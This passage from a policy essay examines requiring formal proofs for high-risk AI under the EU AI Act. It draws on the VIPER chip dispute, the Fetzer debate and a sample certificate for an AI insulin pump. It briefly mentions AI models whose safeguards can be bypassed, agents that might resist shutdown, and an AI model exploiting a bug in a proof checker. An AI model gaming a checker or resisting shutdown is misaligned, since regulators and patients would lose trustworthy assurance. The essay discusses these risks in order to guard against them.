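Narrowing the use is usually the best first step, but operators still carry out the plans. Teichmann notes that the Act requires providers to plan for foreseeable misuse, such as a busy doctor relying too much on an AI system's advice. A tired operator might do the same, so the grade should fall only if the operators check each plan by other means.

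### Waiting for proof, or a ban

The grid agent is an example of a general difficulty. The most capable systems face the strictest verification requirements because they can do the most harm, but engineers can prove the least about them.

One response is to delay such systems. FLI argues that narrower tools could provide almost all the benefits people expect from AGI, and that societies have successfully banned other profitable technologies, such as human cloning. It also argues that a country that builds an uncontrollable system endangers itself most, so it gains little by being first.

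Others reach a similar conclusion from less sweeping premises. Caputo and colleagues observe that attackers can currently remove or bypass the safeguards on AI models, so extremely capable systems may belong in the unacceptable-risk tier whatever their developers do, and should stay off the market until their safeguards are stronger. Teichmann reads the AI Act as also keeping off the market any high-risk system whose risk remains unacceptable after every available measure.

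The other response is that a requirement nobody can meet is a ban, and the law should call it one. A requirement implies that some evidence would satisfy it, but nobody can describe evidence that would prove an agent will never resist shutdown. If legislators think they are voting on a technical standard, they may never weigh what the public would lose under a ban. Companies would also press the authority to accept proof of something easier. A ban can at least specify who may lift it and on what grounds, as FLI's RT4 does.

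The two responses can both be right, since one concerns policy and the other drafting. Waiting may well be justified for an agent that controls a power grid. In that case, the law should bar such agents from controlling a grid until the authority publishes a method for assessing them, and should set a date for reviewing the ban. It can still require proofs of properties that engineers are able to prove, such as the gateway's rule.

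Teichmann suggests that if nobody yet knows how to remove a risk, a provider might argue that it is already as low as practicable and therefore acceptable. That argument is reasonable for a rare local power cut, but not for a failure that could black out a country. The drafter should therefore list in the law the harms for which a provider can't use it.

### Side effects of a mandate

If a mandate measured compliance by the number of proofs, developers would have an incentive to prove easy properties. The hiring tool's developer, for example, could submit a dozen proofs, each showing that the tool doesn't use a field the developer has already deleted. The authority can prevent this by specifying which properties must be proved for each use and requiring developers to list the serious harms that no proof covers.

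Developers might also choose networks that are easier to verify but less accurate, which certified training tends to produce. Requiring networks to meet a minimum accuracy before any proof counts would remove most of this incentive.

Cost is another worry because it falls hardest on small suppliers. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, before any formal proof. If a proof cost €200,000, a company with 20,000 customers would pay €10 per customer, while one with 200 would pay €1,000. Statistical evidence also puts small suppliers at a disadvantage, since they may never see 23,000 applicants. Berendt and colleagues find that large companies dominate the committees that write standards, which gives them more say over the rules. AI is making proofs much cheaper, which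 should narrow the gap. A public body could also help by paying once for a verified gateway or capping program and letting every manufacturer use it.

The shortage of skilled assessors may be harder to fix. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, reports that enforcement of the Act began in August 2026 with 36 officials at EU level, and that eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030. If 200 applications a year each took a specialist four weeks, they would occupy about 18 people full time. National authorities and notified bodies would share the work, but they need training too. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that speakers at a November 2026 conference urged regulatory staff in healthcare to learn more about AI.

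Assessors still need the skills to read the formula, because a proof checker shows only that the proof passed. For an assessor who can't read the formula, a passed proof could be worse than no proof, because the result looks so conclusive. Until more assessors have these skills, a single European laboratory that reviews specifications for all the notified bodies would make better use of the few who do.

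### Requiring proof or accepting it in place of other evidence

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to set safeguards for a risk tier. Under a "risk budget", the regulator sets the acceptable level of risk and each company chooses the cheapest measures that meet it, subject to outside checks. Or the regulator can require particular measures whatever they cost. They think the second approach may be better while the science is immature or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. Their example is protecting a model's weights from theft.

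A mandate for formal proof makes sense if three conditions hold: a failure would cause severe harm before anyone could stop it, the regulator can write the property down in advance, and existing tools can prove it for products of that kind. The pump's cap and the grid's gateway meet all three. Robustness of a large image classifier fails the third, and fairness in hiring fails the first.

Outside those cases, the law should let developers offer a proof in place of other evidence. In earlier industries, developers kept using proof longest where it replaced tests they would otherwise have had to run. A manufacturer that has proved its capping program correct for every input could skip most unit tests but should still test the program on the real pump.

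This approach is weaker than a mandate, since a careless company can keep relying on tests. But the AI Act could tighten it over time, because its requirements refer to the "state of the art". Teichmann argues that a provider probably falls short of the state of the art if comparable systems have already dealt with a risk that its own system leaves open. If most pump makers start to prove their caps, a manufacturer that relies on tests alone may find it hard to show that it complies, even without a law requiring proof. Companies wouldn't know exactly when tests alone had stopped being enough, so the relevant standard should announce a date.

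## Wording the certificate and deciding when it lapses

Most people who rely on a proof, such as hospitals, insurers and patients, can't read the proof file, so their idea of what the proof establishes comes from the wording of the certificate. In Britain, a dispute over such wording led to a lawsuit in 1991.

### VIPER, a microprocessor sold as proved

In 1986 an advisory council to the British government suggested that mathematical proof should eventually be compulsory for any computer system whose failure could kill more than ten people. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes a project that seemed to bring this closer. Three researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a simple microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses. They described it at several levels of detail, from a specification of its instructions down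 to its logic gates, and planned to link the levels by proof.

By 1988 firms were marketing VIPER. A brochure from Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed the technology, advertised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its formal specification. Avra Cohn, a Cambridge researcher who worked on the proofs under contract to RSRE, objected to such claims. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, wrote that, as far as the author knew, nobody had formally proved anything at or near the level of the gates. NASA commissioned a separate assessment, and Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, called the claims of formal verification "unfounded". The evidence for each link was as follows:

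| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Instructions to "major states", the steps in executing each instruction | A complete machine-checked proof of more than a million steps |
| Instructions to a diagram of the chip's main components | An unfinished proof of more than seven million steps |
| Diagram to logic gates | Simulations with more than 6,000 input patterns, without a proof that these covered every case |
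| Logic gates to the physical chip | Tests, since a proof cannot cover this link |

Even the complete proof covered less than a buyer might think. Both of its levels used the same undefined symbol for the arithmetic unit, so the proof would have succeeded even if VIPER added numbers wrongly. The specification also left out one of VIPER's main safety features, which was to stop when the memory failed to respond.

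VIPER sold badly, and in January 1991 Charter sued the ministry, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this, and Charter went into liquidation before the case came to court. The High Court never decided whether the reasoning about VIPER amounted to a proof or whether the advertising had misled anyone. The first question had no obvious answer, because most published mathematics isn't fully formal either. A court might also have asked how much the claim had cost Charter, since MacKenzie notes that VIPER was too slow for many uses and that customers preferred chips they knew.

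Nobody had found a fault in the VIPER chips. In May 1991 the ministry told Parliament that VIPER was still the best available design for safety-critical work (Hansard, 1991). When an MP asked the ministry to accept full responsibility for any deaths caused by design errors in its own systems, the minister replied only that "relevant legal considerations" would apply.

A drafter can restrict the word "proved" in a certificate to statements that a named proof checker has accepted, so that its meaning isn't left to a court. Under that rule, Charter could have advertised only the first link in the table as proved.

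### Fetzer's argument about programs in the world

Three years before the lawsuit, the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that a proof could never guarantee what a real computer does. People can reason with certainty about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is part of a physical process, whose behavior they can learn only from experience.

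In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that it attacked a straw man, because researchers did not claim to offer an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered by distinguishing "absolute" verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to physical systems, from "relative" verification, which can apply to them but is not conclusive.

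The reply that Fetzer was attacking a straw man was more accurate about researchers than about salespeople. The letter recommended one of Cohn's reports on VIPER, which set out the limits of the proof, but Charter's brochure claimed a proof about a chip. VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, later cited Fetzer in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report and accepted that nobody can strictly claim a proof of a physical device.

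Other responses went too far in one direction or the other. *Fetzer* (Ladkin 2019), a message to a system-safety mailing list, takes five lines to refute the literal claim that verifying a program is impossible. It points out that every program satisfies a specification so weak that it is always true, but a certificate for such a specification would be worthless. *Deductive program verification (a practitioner's commentary)* (1992) argues that a proof about an algorithm cannot even be relevant to what a real computer does. The tests on the CompCert compiler suggest otherwise, since they found no wrong code from the stages its proof covered.

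A certificate should make every claim about a product conditional on its assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, and give the evidence for each one.

### A sample certificate for the insulin pump

Suppose that a notified body certifies the insulin pump whose capping program limits the AI model to 2 units an hour. The certificate might read as follows, with invented names and numbers:

| Entry | Sample wording |
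|---|---|
| Covered | Capping program 3.2, compiled file with fingerprint 8f41…c07e, on processor K7 |
| Recorded but not covered | AI model 5.0, weights file with fingerprint 52ba…19d3 |
| Property in symbols | d(n − 11) + … + d(n) ≤ 200 for every n ≥ 12, where d(n) is the nth dose ordered, in hundredths of a unit |
| Property in words | The program never orders more than 2 units of insulin in any 12 doses in a row |
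| Input domain | Every sequence of requests, each a whole number from 0 to 65,535 |
| Tools | Proof assistant Rocq 9.0, with processor model 1.4 |
| Independent check | The notified body reran the proof on its own computer, where the tools also rejected a planted false claim |
| Not examined | The AI model, the glucose sensor, blocked tubes, mealtime doses, and whether 2 units suits a given patient |
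| Validity ends | When the capping program or its processor changes, when an assumption fails, or on 1 March 2030 |

The assumptions need a list of their own, with evidence for each and the name of whoever keeps checking it:

- **The timer runs the program at most once every five minutes.** The proof is about 12 doses, and only the timer turns that into an hour. The manufacturer tested the timer in heat and cold.
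- **Nothing else can drive the motor.** An engineer inspected the circuit, and a security team tried to bypass the program.
- **The record of past doses survives a loss of power.** The manufacturer cut the power 1,000 times at random moments without losing a record. With 99 percent confidence, this shows only that losses happen in fewer than about 1 in 200 power cuts.
- **The motor delivers within 5 percent of the dose ordered.** Bench tests support this. It means that a patient could receive 2.1 units in an hour although the program never orders more than 2.
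- **The processor follows the formal model.** The manufacturer compared the two on a large set of test programs.

Now compare a slogan that the marketing department might prefer: "Our AI insulin pump is mathematically proven safe."

The phrase "our AI insulin pump" suggests that the proof covers the whole product, including the AI model, but it covers only one small program. The slogan also doesn't specify a version, so customers would expect the claim to hold after every update.

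"Safe" is the most serious exaggeration. The proved limit is 2 units an hour, which could still be too much for a patient who has skipped lunch or too little for one who has just eaten. A doctor who believed the slogan might watch a new patient less closely.

The phrase "mathematically proven" omits the conditions under which the proof holds. A reader of the full certificate can see that a pump may exceed the dose cap if it loses its dose record, and can ask what happens when a patient switches to a replacement pump, whose record starts empty. Someone who sees only the phrase has no reason to ask this. An outsider also could not check the claim, because the phrase doesn't identify the tools used or anyone who reran the proof.

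A short public summary can still be accurate: "A proof shows that the pump's software never orders more than 2 units of insulin an hour, if its timer, memory and processor work correctly. It does not show that this dose is right for you."

Others have asked for most of these entries before. Cohn wanted anyone who called a system "verified" to state which features the proof left out, how detailed the models were and what the proof assumed. Keles argues that these disclosures matter more now that AI has made proofs common. When a proof took years, readers could assume that the researchers had not chosen a trivial property, because their reputations depended on it. Some recent announcements already meet much of this standard. Keles reports that Anthropic and Theorem's work on open-source libraries and Google DeepMind's verification work on the messaging app Signal both came with a statement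 of their limitations and of what the proofs assume.

### Checking the proof without trusting the developer

The assessor has to read the claim itself, but a proof checker can save them from having to follow the developer's reasoning. *Coinductive Program Verification* explains that they can skip the reasoning only if the logic is sound, the checker is trustworthy and no hardware error affected the check.

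VIPER shows why a machine should check proofs. One of its designers spent three weeks proving the first link by hand. Cohn's machine-checked version took six months and exposed errors in the design description that the hand proof had missed. For instance, VIPER was supposed to reject illegal instructions, but in the description it checked the previous instruction instead of the new one. The chips did not have these errors, which also shows how loosely the description was connected to the product.

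Cohn also described an idea for "proof deliverables", a standard format that would let one site mechanically check proofs from another. Modern proof assistants make this fairly easy. An assessor of the pump would:

1. write the theorem independently, or copy it from the relevant standard;
2. confirm that the developer proved exactly that theorem;
3. list every axiom the proof uses, and match each one to an assumption on the certificate;
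4. run the checker on a clean computer.

The third step matters because a developer could add an axiom such as "the dose record is always correct", and the checker would accept it. For proofs in the language Lean, a tool called comparator automates much of this work, and Keles says it is becoming the standard way to validate a new proof. An AI model might also find a proof that exploits a bug in the checker, so it is sensible to check proofs of important properties with a second checker written by different people.

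Neural network verifiers can also produce checkable proofs. To prove that the small absolute-value network never outputs more than 1.5, the verifier could write down the two cases from its split at x = 0, with a contradiction for each. In the first case, a counterexample would need x to be above 1.5 and at most 1, and subtracting one condition from the other gives 0 > 0.5. A checker only has to redo the subtraction in exact fractions and confirm that the cases cover the whole range, so it can be far simpler than the verifier. But the proof file may be very long, because it has to list every case.

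If a verifier produces no such file, the assessor has to trust the tool. The evidence for that trust, which engineers call *tool qualification*, includes a fixed version and settings, a record of known bugs, and trials on claims already known to be true or false. Aviation rules require more evidence for a tool that could insert an error into the product, such as a compiler, than for one that could only miss an error.

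The proof of the dose cap doesn't involve the AI model's weights, so the developer can keep them secret. A proof about the network itself does use the weights, so an assessor needs them to rerun it. Annex VII of the AI Act lets a notified body see a trained model's parameters only after a reasoned request, once other reasonable means have proved insufficient. A drafter who wants assessors to rerun proofs about networks should make that access routine.

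The assessor could run the verifier at the developer's premises, on a computer cut off from the internet, and leave with only the result and the fingerprint of the weights file. That protects the weights, but the assessor has to control the computer's software, since a rigged machine could print any result. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that the check succeeded without revealing the file. They take far more computing than the check itself, so they suit small networks best.

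### Where the proof fits in a safety case

A safety case is the argument that a whole product is safe enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects the two. It lists formal methods as one of seven families of evidence; others include test results, expert judgement and data from use.

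Part of the pump's safety case could look like this:

- **Main claim:** the pump is acceptably safe for adults with type 1 diabetes at home.
  - **Claim 1:** severe low glucose happens less than once in ten patient-years.
    - The program never orders more than 2 units in 12 doses. *Evidence: the proof.*
    - The motor delivers what the program orders. *Evidence: bench tests.*
    - With that cap and the glucose monitor, severe low glucose is rare enough. *Evidence: a patient trial.*
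  - **Claim 2:** patients get enough insulin. *Evidence: the trial.*
  - **Claim 3:** patients notice the alarms and respond in time. *Evidence: tests with users.*

The proof supports a single line of the argument. If it were wrong, Claim 1 would lose much of its support, because the trial might not include the rare request that a faulty cap would let through. The proof does not strengthen Claim 2. Setting out the argument this way also lets an authority see where more evidence would help. A second proof of the cap would add very little, while a longer trial could strengthen two of the three claims.

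### When a change ends the certificate

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider described in advance in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

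This legal test doesn't determine which proofs still hold. The table shows how five changes affect three pieces of evidence about the pump. The middle column assumes the manufacturer has also proved that a higher glucose reading never lowers the dose the AI model requests. The AI model and the capping program run on separate chips.

| Change | Proof of the dose cap | Proof about the AI model | Trial on low glucose |
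|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the AI model | Holds | Lapses | Lapses |
| Quantising its weights | Holds | Lapses, unless it covers the quantised version | Needs a comparison of old and new doses |
| New chip for the AI model | Holds if the AI model still can't reach the motor | Holds if it allows for the new chip's rounding | Needs a comparison of old and new doses |
| New chip for the capping program | Lapses | Holds | Holds if the doses stay the same |
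| Use in children | Holds, but 2 units may be too much | Holds within the proved input ranges | Lapses |

If the manufacturer's first assessment described monthly retraining, each update is legally a planned change and the approval continues, but the proof about the AI model lapses every month. Use in children changes the intended purpose, so the law requires a new assessment, but the proof of the dose cap remains valid. A certificate therefore needs its own list of changes that end each claim, and the provider should have to rerun the affected proofs before releasing an update.

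Rerunning the verification often takes little work. If the manufacturer changes only the pump's screen, the capping program's fingerprint stays the same and its proof needs no changes. If engineers edit the capping program, they can usually keep the parts of the proof that concern unchanged functions. They have to verify a retrained network from scratch, though this may take only minutes if the network is small.

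Engineers can also make a proof easier to reuse by proving more than they need at first. If they prove the cap for any limit L instead of 2, a doctor could set a different limit for each patient without a new proof. But the proof would have to cover changes to the limit during use. Suppose a patient's previous 11 doses add up to 1.6 units and the doctor lowers L from 2 to 1. The program calculates the next dose as L minus the previous doses, which is now −0.6 units. On a processor that stores doses as numbers without a sign, that could wrap round to a very large dose. The engineers would have to add a rule that the dose is never below zero, and the certificate would have to say that a lower limit takes up to an hour to have its full effect.

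Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and may change without notice. A certificate that names one weights file is then of little use, because the application's provider may not know when it has lapsed. The provider could buy a contractual right to a fixed version. If it can't, the certificate should cover only the software around the model. Lee and colleagues also propose a public-sector registry of checked safety cases. It could show buyers whether the certificate for a given version is still in force.

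### What monitoring has to report

As Buscemi and colleagues note, the AI Act relies on monitoring after approval as well as on a certificate issued at one moment. The Act requires providers to collect data on how their systems perform, and medical device law has its own duties to report accidents. For a product with a proved property, the manufacturer should also report:

- **The fingerprint of the software in each pump.** Some pumps will have missed an update, and others may run a version that nobody verified.
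- **Every failed assumption**, such as a pump that lost its dose record when the battery ran out.
- **How often the cap cuts a request.** If the share rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 after retraining, the proof still holds, but the AI model may have got worse, or patients may be getting too little insulin.
- **Any breach of the proved property.** If 12 doses in a row ever exceed 2 units, either an assumption has failed or the proof is wrong. The authority should suspend the certificate until someone finds out which, because every pump runs the same program.

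How quickly a claim is withdrawn matters as much as what it says. Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency", essentially the delay between a change that undermines a claim and the claim's withdrawal. Suppose a manufacturer learns on Monday that a batch of memory chips can lose the dose record, and warns users on Friday. If 10,000 pumps contain those chips, they will make 11.5 million dosing decisions in those four days under a certificate that no longer holds. An authority could set a maximum delay and use an unannounced drill to test whether manufacturers can meet it.
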